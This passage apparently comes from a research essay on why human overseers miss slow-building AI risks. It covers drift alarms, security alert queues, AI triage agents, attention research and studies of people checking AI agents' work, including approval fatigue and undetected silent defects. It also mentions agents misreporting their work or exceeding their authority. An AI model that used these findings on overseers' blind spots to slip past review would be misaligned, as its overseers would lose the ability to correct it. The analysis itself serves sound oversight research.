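Some slow changes spread across many measures, none of which moves far. Suppose 16 independent measures of users' reliance on the chatbot each rise by half a standard deviation. A three-sigma rule on any one of them takes 155 readings on average to trigger an alert. If the software adds up all 16 z-scores and divides by 4, the noise stays at one standard deviation but the shift grows to two, and the same rule triggers an alert in about six readings. Sixteen separate alarms would produce an alert after about ten readings, but they would also produce a false one every 23 readings when nothing had changed, so an overseer would have little reason to trust any of them.

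Sometimes adding up the measures would not help either, because only the relationship between them changes. Say 20 percent of chats happen late at night and 10 percent concern personal troubles. At first the two are unrelated, so 2 percent of chats are both. Later, 8 percent are both, because most people with personal troubles now write at night. The totals are still 20 and 10 percent, so a dashboard with one panel for each would show two flat lines. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) addresses this problem in e-commerce by testing the joint distribution of the data, meaning how often different values occur together. An AI company could do the same if someone thought to examine those measures together.

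Fixed tests can reveal drift in a model's behavior, but they can't measure further improvement once a model solves every task. Suppose a developer gives every new version the same 100 hacking tasks, and four versions in a row solve 80, 95, 100 and 100 of them. The fourth version may be far more capable than the third, but no alarm rule can detect the difference because their scores are the same. To measure it, the developer has to write harder tasks and give them to the older versions as well, so that the new scores have a baseline.

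### Drift alarms in practice

Drift alarms for machine-learning systems usually compare recent inputs or outputs with a reference set. There is little evidence that they work in live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in a live system. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic publishing, and much of it consisted of vendors' claims.

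Gradual drift is also harder for detectors to catch. In *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a detector for wireless networks found an abrupt step in interference within a few hundred samples but took about ten times as long to find a gradual ramp. In about a quarter of the runs, it missed some changes in network load entirely. The delay depended on how sharply conditions changed rather than on the size of the change.

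Yet drift alarms can also be too sensitive, which Naveed and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for systems with a lot of data. The invented chatbot handles about 43 million messages a day. If 1 percent of them concern personal troubles, and random sampling is the only source of noise, a rise to 1.005 percent would cross the three-sigma limit. Almost any holiday or news story would cause a rise that large. An overseer who widens the limits until these alerts stop may also miss the slow trend.

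Practitioners describe the same difficulty. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who work on such systems in banking, e-commerce and other industries. One said it was easy to see when a measure went up or down, but the "tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down." Another team learned only after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. Broad monitoring produced many false positives, and one team had started to treat a change as important only when several signals moved together. That makes alarms more believable, but if each signal must first cross its own threshold, the team will still miss a change that is small in every signal.

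The system that monitors product recommendations at Target, the US retailer, has a separate check for slow decline (Nesen, Reddy and colleagues, 2026, in *MOSS*). An AI model rates the recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours, and the software compares the average for the last seven days with the average for the last 30. A gap of one point triggers a warning. This catches declines that no single run would reveal, but it too misses declines that are slow enough. If ratings fell by half a point a month, the two averages would stay only about 0.2 points apart, and after six months the ratings would be three points lower without a warning. The company's staff chose the thresholds by judgment, partly to limit alert fatigue, in which people respond less after many alerts that needed no action. Nesen and colleagues have not yet measured how long the check takes to detect a real decline.

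*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, reports that repeated drift alarms with no clear action attached lead some teams to ignore or switch off their monitoring. This finding comes from a single study, and the review does not say how common the problem is. The review also cites an analysis of 53,925 open-source projects in which developers adopted drift monitoring much less than simple tools for tracking experiments. Many open-source projects never serve real users, though, so the figures may be a poor guide to practice at large AI companies.

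Most of these failures come from the alarm rule, not the telemetry. In the worked example, the same readings produce either no alarm or an alarm on day 24, depending on the baseline. Only the test at its ceiling lacks the information needed to detect a change. Live data can help people find trends, and a practitioner in one of the focus groups credited analysts who "see the data live" with noticing new ones quickly. A company could catch many slow changes by adding a fixed baseline to the telemetry it already has. But that alarm would also go off for growth, holidays and new releases, and a person would have to find the cause each time.

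## How alert queues use up analysts' time

An analyst investigating an alert usually has many more alerts waiting. The best-documented alert queues are those of security operations centers (SOCs), where researchers have counted the alerts, interviewed the analysts and tested their judgment.

### The path of an alert

An alert starts with a detection rule, such as "more than 100 failed logins from one address in a minute." Monitoring software applies hundreds or thousands of these rules to a company's network and computers. The resulting alerts go to a central log system called a SIEM (security information and event management). *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how the SIEM combines alerts with other logs and with background facts about the organization's machines, and how an analyst then decides whether the result points to a real attack.

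*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji et al., 2019) reports that larger SOCs divide this work into tiers. Tier 1 analysts watch the queue live and either close each alert or pass it on. Tier 2 analysts investigate what happened and which systems it affected, and can block traffic or disable an account. Above them, some organizations employ threat hunters, who search for attackers that no rule has caught. In smaller teams, the same people do all of this.

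Threat hunting is the closest thing in a SOC to looking for slow risks, because analysts start it without an alert. It is also the easiest of an analyst's tasks to put off. Alahmadi and colleagues point out that checking alerts and adjusting noisy tools takes time analysts could have spent on hunting, and that some SOCs judge staff by how many tickets they close. Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task model describes this situation, in which rewarding measured work draws effort away from other work. One manager in Kokulu and colleagues' study had 30 minutes to contain the most urgent incidents and 48 hours for the least urgent. A search for an attacker who may not exist has no such deadline.

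### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if real attacks are rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is a real attack, and a detector catches 99 percent of real attacks but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. A million cases would then produce these alerts:

| | Cases | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless activity | 999,900 | 9,999 |
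| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or about 1 percent. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alert) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the base rate (the share of cases that are real attacks), d is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising d barely helps, since catching every attack would add only one real alert to the 99. Cutting f from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise the share of alerts that are real to 9 percent.

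In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alerts would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only 2 percent would be real, and Axelsson thought that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. His arithmetic is sound, but he had no data on how people respond.

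### Four years of alerts at one SOC

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the alert load at a nine-person SOC that protects a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois. The SOC's network monitoring tool produced 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. It averaged about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020, though a flood of automated scans in early 2018 inflated that figure. From December 2020, when the SOC had better rules, the average was about 25,000 a day.

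By then the SOC was also blocking some suspicious addresses automatically, which dealt with 45 percent of the alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day. If all nine staff worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing else, each would have to clear an alert every 19 seconds.

The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack (an intruder got in or did damage) | 1,114 | 0.01% |
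| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

A benign trigger is a correct alert about something harmless, such as a security scan that the center had ordered itself. Most of the alerts with a known cause were therefore accurate detections that required no action.

Even the 0.01 percent figure overstates how easy the true attacks were to see, because one attack caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two attacks in that period caused 13 between them.

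The noisy break-in began at 3:42 one morning in November 2021, when an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password. No alert came until two minutes later, when the intruder used the server to scan 250 outside machines within five seconds. An analyst cut the server off at 7:11. About a month earlier, the same attacker had scanned the center's network on five different days and set off five alerts, but these were too weak a signal to stand out among the thousands that arrived every day. Some SOCs now add up such weak signals before alerting anyone, a method called risk-based alerting. Yang and colleagues note that the break-in might have been hard to detect if the intruder had stayed quiet afterward.

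Of the 11 true attacks over the whole four years, four produced no useful network alerts. The owners of the stolen accounts discovered two of them, and the SOC learned of the other two through other tools or outside parties. The alerts failed when an intruder took only a little data, such as passwords and meeting notes, or sent only a few phishing emails. In one case, an intruder used the center's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which no rule covered. The SOC then wrote a rule that later detected someone mining from an internal account.

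This is the closest the SOC research comes to showing that slow threats get less attention, but quiet attacks are not always slow. The study also omits attacks that nobody ever discovered. The same problem affects a more reassuring result from the SOC's records since 2002, that staff detected 66 percent of attacks on the day they began. Investigators could establish a start time for only 123 of the 227 recorded attacks, and slow intrusions are probably harder to date than sudden ones.

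True attacks also took a long time to resolve. Investigations of the 28 attacks after 2016 with usable dates lasted 53 days on average and 253 at most. These are calendar days, not days of full-time work, but 65 percent of attacks with recorded investigators needed at least two analysts.

### What analysts say about the load

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One lead analyst estimated that 99 percent of alerts were false but added that "we still have to look at them." When the researchers asked further, they found that most of these were benign triggers. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, which is also the name of a database command that deletes data. Every sale set off an alert for a hacking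 attempt, and the SOC could not switch the rule off.

Three years earlier, however, 15 of the 18 SOC analysts and managers that Kokulu and colleagues interviewed had said that false positives were not a major problem. A more common complaint, raised by 71 percent of analysts and 60 percent of managers, was that they couldn't see all of the network they were supposed to protect. These people had more trouble with the measuring step than with the queue.

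Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a false positive. Someone who doesn't count benign triggers can truthfully report few false positives and still spend the day closing harmless alerts. Staff in Kokulu and colleagues' study also adjusted noisy rules as they came across them, but one manager warned that he could get rid of every false positive only by missing some real attacks. A SOC may have a manageable queue because it has stopped looking for certain things. We can't tell from either study which experience is more typical, because both samples were small and the researchers recruited largely through people they knew or through senior managers.

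Analysts who get too many alerts cope by suppressing whole classes of them, skimming the queue by severity, and relying too heavily on the severity scores that tools assign, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 works. These habits should do the most harm when a threat is slow, since each sign of it tends to look minor, but the survey did not test this. Its evidence that alert fatigue worsens analysts' decisions comes mainly from analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports.

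In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European SOC six real cases from its records, with about five minutes for each. The analysts made 72 judgments and got 60 right, or 83 percent. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so calling every case a false alarm would have scored 67 percent.

Analysts correctly explained only 22 of their 60 correct judgments. In one case, software developers' ordinary work had set off the alerts. Eleven analysts recognized the false alarm, but only one could say why it was false, and some admitted that the activity had simply felt normal. Many complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or in the company's database of machines. Experience and confidence did not predict who would explain a case well.

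A sense of what is normal may help an analyst notice a sudden attack, but it could be a poor guide to gradual change, because a slow trend can come to feel normal too. This is still a guess, since the test included no gradual case.

### The firefighting loop

A heavy queue can also make itself heavier. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe how this happens in many kinds of companies. A team's output depends on how many hours it works and how much it gets done per hour, which they call its capability. Capability grows with training, maintenance and better methods, and declines without them.

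When a team falls behind, its managers press for more work. People work longer hours until they can't add any more, then take time from maintenance and improvement. This seems to succeed at first, because capability takes months to decline. Then each hour achieves less, the team falls further behind, and the managers press harder. By then, few people trace the trouble to the maintenance the team skipped long before. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap, and Repenning also uses the term "firefighting trap."

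In a SOC, prevention would include fixing noisy rules, looking for badly configured servers and hunting for hidden attackers. Imagine a team with 100 hours a week, which spends H hours on incidents and the rest on prevention. New software and new kinds of attack add 6 hours to the incident work every week, while each hour of prevention removes 0.2 hours:

H_(t+1) = H_t + 6 − 0.2 × (100 − H_t)

With 70 hours on incidents and 30 on prevention, the two effects cancel and the load stays the same. If one bad week pushes incident work to 72 hours, only 28 hours remain for prevention. That removes 5.6 hours of incident work instead of 6, so the following week brings 72.4 hours of incidents. The excess over 70 grows by a fifth every week, and after 15 weeks the team has no time for prevention. A single good week at 68 hours would start the opposite trend, and after 15 weeks incidents would take only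 39 hours. Real teams are less fragile, since they can hire people or work overtime for a while, but the example shows how a small disturbance can have a lasting effect.

The evidence for the loop comes mostly from manufacturing. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, developed the theory from 64 interviews about two projects in one division of a US carmaker, after both projects had ended. They also drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as oil, chemicals and telecommunications.

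The best numbers come from the chemical company Du Pont, which had been spending more on maintenance than the industry's leaders while its plants ran less of the time. At plants that joined a planned maintenance program, the average time between pump failures rose by 12 percent with each doubling of operating experience, and maintenance costs fell by 20 percent. At 23 comparable plants outside the program, the improvement was 5 percent and costs rose by 7 percent. At a BP refinery in Ohio that adopted the same approach, maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. These results fit the theory well but don't prove it, because the plants that joined may already have had better managers, and the refinery's staff were also fighting to save it from closure.

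None of these data come from a SOC, and maintenance doesn't keep attackers from trying the way it keeps pumps from failing. The Illinois SOC fits the theory in part. Yang and colleagues blame the database break-in partly on too little internal scanning, a preventive job that might have found the account with no password. But the SOC also automated almost half of its alerts and wrote new rules after attacks, so a busy SOC can still find time for prevention.

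### When AI does the triage

AI agents could free up analysts' time by taking over first-line triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario. Each agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs for related activity, then closed the alert or escalated it to a person.

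The five designs missed between 40 and 70 percent of the attack alerts. An agent often searched for related activity, found nothing and took that as a reason to close the alert. One design closed 99 percent of attack alerts when its searches came back empty, compared with 30 percent when they returned any records. Having an agent review its own decision didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and overturned 79 right ones.

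The researchers then built a system that divides the work among several agents. One plans the investigation and gives a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third makes the final decision. The system also requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one. It missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and escalated 18.4 percent of all alerts. The tests used GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model that newer ones have long since surpassed. A much smaller open model did almost as well in the same system, which suggests that dividing the work accounted for much of the improvement.

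The share of escalations that are correct still depends on the base rate of attacks. The reported figures imply that the system wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2 percent. Attacks made up 18 percent of the test, so nearly all of the system's escalations were correct. If only one alert in 10,000 were real, fewer than 1 percent of its escalations would be correct. Even so, at the same error rate, the system could cut the Illinois SOC's 13,800 remaining alerts a day to about 160, which nine people could read.

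The experiment did not test whether analysts would spend the hours they saved on slow threats. Nearly all of its attack alerts came from automated probing of websites, which is noisy and quick. Every investigation began with an alert, so the system could not investigate threats that triggered none. An agent that treats an empty search as a sign of safety would probably do worst against an intruder who leaves few traces. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small share of research on AI alert screening had tested its tools in working SOCs.

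### From intruders to AI harms

The SOC studies show that analysts can be overloaded and that attacks get past them. None of the four compares how slow and fast threats fare in the same queue. To do that, researchers would have to match slow and fast threats by how much damage they could do, then track each from the first recorded sign to the first response.

A security operations center can often establish eventually whether an intruder got into a network, and so learn what it missed. AI overseers can't determine as clearly whether a user has come to rely too much on a chatbot. But most slow AI harms may be easier to find than an intruder, if someone has time to look, because nobody is trying to hide them.

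OpenAI puts the rate of emotional reliance at 0.03 percent of messages. At that base rate, if a classifier were as accurate as the detector above, about 3 percent of the messages it flagged would show emotional reliance. On the hypothetical chatbot, it would flag about 440,000 messages a day.

If the true rate doubled to 0.06 percent, the number of flags would rise by only 3 percent. A chart with a fixed baseline would still show that rise as long as the classifier's error rate held steady. But even a careful overseer who reviewed 200 of the alerts would find about 11 real cases instead of 6, a difference that is easy to attribute to chance.

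The longer each alert takes, the less time an overseer has for trends. The invented chatbot's queue receives about 216 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, they take 36 hours, more than one person on duty around the clock could handle, so the backlog grows every day. At five minutes each, the pace in Moosmann and colleagues' test, they take 18 hours, which leaves six hours a day for everything else.

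## What people notice on a screen, and what they overlook

An overseer who keeps up with the alert queue still has to notice slow trends on the other panels. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people watch displays, mostly with pilots, radiologists and student volunteers. More recently, researchers have tested people who check the work of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Most of these experiments last minutes or hours, but a slow risk can take months to show.

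### Where the eye goes

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studies pilots, developed a model called SEEV to predict where people look in a busy workspace such as a cockpit. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots. Each area of the display gets a score, and the simulated pilot is more likely to look at areas with higher scores:

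Score = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

S is salience, or how much a change in that area stands out. EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head there. EX is expectancy, or how often the viewer expects something new there, and V is the value of the information for the viewer's tasks. The lowercase letters are weights.

Gore and colleagues rate the salience of an event from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for flashing. The other three terms run from 0 to 1. Expectancy depends on how often the information changes in a way the viewer can't predict. During a controlled descent, the altimeter falls at a constant rate, so its expectancy is zero. By this logic, a dashboard line that rises by the same small amount every week would score zero.

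Suppose the company behind the invented chatbot adds a line showing how many users bring it their personal troubles each quarter. The line is on a second monitor, 45 degrees to the side, which gives an effort of 45/90 = 0.5. The flashing alert count is straight ahead. The overseer gives watching for incidents an importance of 0.8 and watching for slow risks 0.2. Each panel serves only one of these tasks, and all the weights are 1.

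| | Flashing alert count | Quarterly line |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 4 | 0 |
| Effort | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expectancy | 1 | 0 |
| Value | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Score | 5.8 | −0.3 |

Without the flashing, the alert count still scores 1.8. Moving the line next to it raises the line's score to only 0.2. Even an overseer who cared only about slow risks would then be drawn equally to both panels, at 1 each, because the alert count keeps changing. Different weights would give different results, but the line is at a disadvantage on every term.

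Looking rarely at a line with a low score isn't necessarily a mistake. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, point out that SEEV can also describe where people *should* look to gather the most important information, and that experts come closer to this ideal than novices. A line that changes once a quarter may need only one careful look a quarter. The model gives a reason to worry that this look will be late or hurried, but it doesn't show that overseers should watch the line constantly.

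*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that the SEEV model's predictions accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in how long pilots looked at each area in studies of small aircraft, and 75 percent in a Boeing 747 simulator. The team then extended the model to predict whether pilots would notice an unexpected event, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light, and compared its predictions with data from 25 flight-simulator studies. The correlation was 0.73, though across only six conditions.

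Pilots in those studies missed 48 percent of the first surprises in an experiment and 29 percent of later ones, which fits the idea that people overlook what they don't expect. The difference came entirely from events outside the window. On the instrument panel, which is more like a dashboard, pilots missed 41 percent of both first and later surprises.

A result closer to the claim about dashboards comes from pilots who flew with a "highway in the sky," a vivid display that draws the planned route as a path to follow. They missed 55 percent of the first surprises outside the window, compared with 33 percent for pilots without it. An engaging live display can therefore draw attention away from things it doesn't show. But pilots had only seconds to catch these sudden events, and the model counts an event as missed if the pilot hasn't looked at it within 7.5 seconds. The result may not apply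 to a slow trend that stays on the screen for months.

People don't always notice the most eye-catching signal. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens note in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that a viewer's task and the rest of the display also affect whether the viewer notices an alert.

An overseer who looks at the line must then stop handling alerts to investigate it. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria combined 31 experiments on how people switch between tasks when they can't do them all at once. People stayed with their current task about 60 percent of the time, and when tasks differed in difficulty, they chose the easier one 63 percent of the time. In other experiments from the same laboratory, with four competing tasks, people favored a salient, easy task over one they rated as more interesting and more important. Closing an alert is usually salient and fairly easy,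 while finding out why a line has risen is neither. But the choices in these experiments were often only about a second apart, so they are weak evidence about how someone divides a working week.

### Rare targets and second targets

People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, they gave up sooner, often before they had searched long enough to find one.

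Some of these misses may have been slips of the finger by people used to pressing "no." *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that rarity made little difference to how often volunteers missed targets when they could correct their previous answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching harder, luggage-like pictures still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

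A hospital study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, is more relevant to a screen that someone watches for months. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's ordinary workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, and missed 12 percent. They may have read more carefully in a test session, but the study suggests that long experience doesn't stop people from missing rare targets. An overseer who has seen a flat trend panel every morning for six months may likewise miss a change when it appears.

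Acute incidents are also easy to miss because they are rare. The SOC in Illinois had only a handful of real break-ins among its millions of alerts. But a classifier can flag a possible jailbreak for an overseer, while overseers usually have to notice slow trends on their own.

Finding one problem can also make people less likely to report another. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search," and they first explained it as stopping the search too soon. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) tested it in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays, half of which showed an abnormality. They read each X-ray twice, once as it was and once with a simulated nodule added. The nodule made them more reluctant to report the other abnormality, but it didn't shorten their inspections or make them worse at telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones.

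Large AI services usually have at least one open incident, so their overseers may nearly always be like a radiologist who has already found the nodule. They might see users relying more on the chatbot and hesitate to report it during an outage. Unlike a radiologist, who normally reads an X-ray once, an overseer can look at the trend again the next day, but the experiment can't show whether the reluctance would last that long.

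SEEV also doesn't account for people looking straight at something without noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at it. An overseer who scans a usage chart for outages could similarly miss a change in what people use the chatbot for.

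### Gradual changes and long watches

A sudden change usually attracts the eye because something seems to move. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) removed this cue by changing photographs gradually. Over 12 seconds, an object faded in or out, or part of the scene changed color. The volunteers knew something would change and were searching for it, but they often missed changes that would have been obvious if sudden.

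The photographs did not show how they had looked before. A panel that shows only the latest number has the same weakness, since the overseer must remember last month's value to see a rise. A chart shows earlier values, but only as far back as its time axis goes. The invented chatbot's group of troubled users grows by 2 percent a week, or about 0.3 percent a day. On a chart 10 centimeters high that starts at zero, with the line halfway up, one day's growth would raise the line by about 0.14 millimeters. A one-year chart of the same data would make the rise obvious.

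The experiment applies well to live panels that show the past few hours, but poorly to charts of the whole year. An overseer watching a live panel may be more likely to miss a change than the volunteers, who knew there was one to find.

Attention also declines during a long watch. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, Mackworth (1948) asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, for two hours. They had to press a key when the pointer occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second, and their performance declined little after that.

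This finding does little to explain why overseers miss slow risks, though it is often used to explain why people miss things on monitoring screens. The volunteers got worse within half an hour, not from month to month, and an overseer starts each shift rested. A double step was over in a second, but an overseer who misses a trend at the end of a long shift can still see it the next morning. If anything, declining vigilance should hurt detection of brief, acute incidents more. It matters for slow risks mainly if overseers leave checking trends until the end of the shift, when they are tired.

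### Checking an AI agent's work

In the recent tests with AI agents, one person checks one agent's work on a single task. None of the tests involves many agents or a harm that builds up over weeks. But they do test whether people find errors that trigger no alarm, and overseers need the same ability to catch slow risks.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser to answer questions and complete errands. In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. The agent's most common mistake, made six times, was to estimate a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three of the people affected noticed.

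The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. People caught 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

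For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list. The interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The table gives the effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

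| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when people missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new interface seemed to help people find errors faster, but with only 12 participants, the true effect could be zero. Only the increase in misplaced confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. The figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old interface.

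The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. They had based the marks on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement could appear as met when it wasn't. Dashboards could create the same problem, because an overseer may take a green panel to mean that all is well when it shows only that the measures behind it are within their limits.

*Looks Fine to Me* examines in more detail how checks fail. Each of its 36 participants did six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a supplied test in two, and passed the test but contained a silent defect in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

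Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. Much of their checking could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the resulting balance would not be zero.

| How far participants got | Silent defects (of 71) |
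|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the supplied test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The biggest loss came when people checked without a clear idea of what might be wrong. An overseer who opens every panel each morning could do the same. When participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases.

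People paid closer attention after a visible failure, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, an overseer who becomes more careful after an incident might relax again long before a slow trend becomes visible.

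People improved with feedback, fixing 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. People overseeing risks that develop slowly seldom get this kind of feedback.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways an agent can depart from what its user wanted, such as exceeding its authority or misreporting what it did. Users thought the more severe failures were harder to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who had only imagined it. The study did not test whether users actually notice these failures, and participants could not report any they had never discovered.

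### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that people get worse at checking agents the longer they do it. An agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than its user can follow and keeps asking for approval, so the user starts approving out of habit. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it. Developers may then treat the approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, which would reward confident, easily skimmed summaries and make careful checking even less likely.

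Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without looking at them. It resembles alert fatigue, but the person is responding to requests for permission instead of warnings. Mitchell and colleagues cite thin evidence for it: a company's engineering post, a website with an anonymous author, a working paper on attacks against agents, and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles. The engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. But companies that sell agents also benefit if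 people accept agents that ask for permission less often.

In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

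The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who saw more than 50 requests may have differed from the rest in other ways. But even early in a session, testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures. Rarity may explain some of them, since only one dangerous command appeared among many routine ones. The testers' own files also weren't at risk, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

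The company's usage data suggest that people are more critical when they have something substantial to review. Users approved 97 percent of individual permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. This may be because plans need changing more often than commands do. Even so, the gap is evidence that people who work with agents still exercise some judgment.

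Mitchell and colleagues have stronger evidence that people lose skills when AI does part of their work. They cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious growths, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterward, when doctors at the same clinics worked without the tool, that rate was 22.4 percent. The study is unusually relevant because it covered months of real practice, but because it was observational, changes in the patients or the workload might explain part of the decline.

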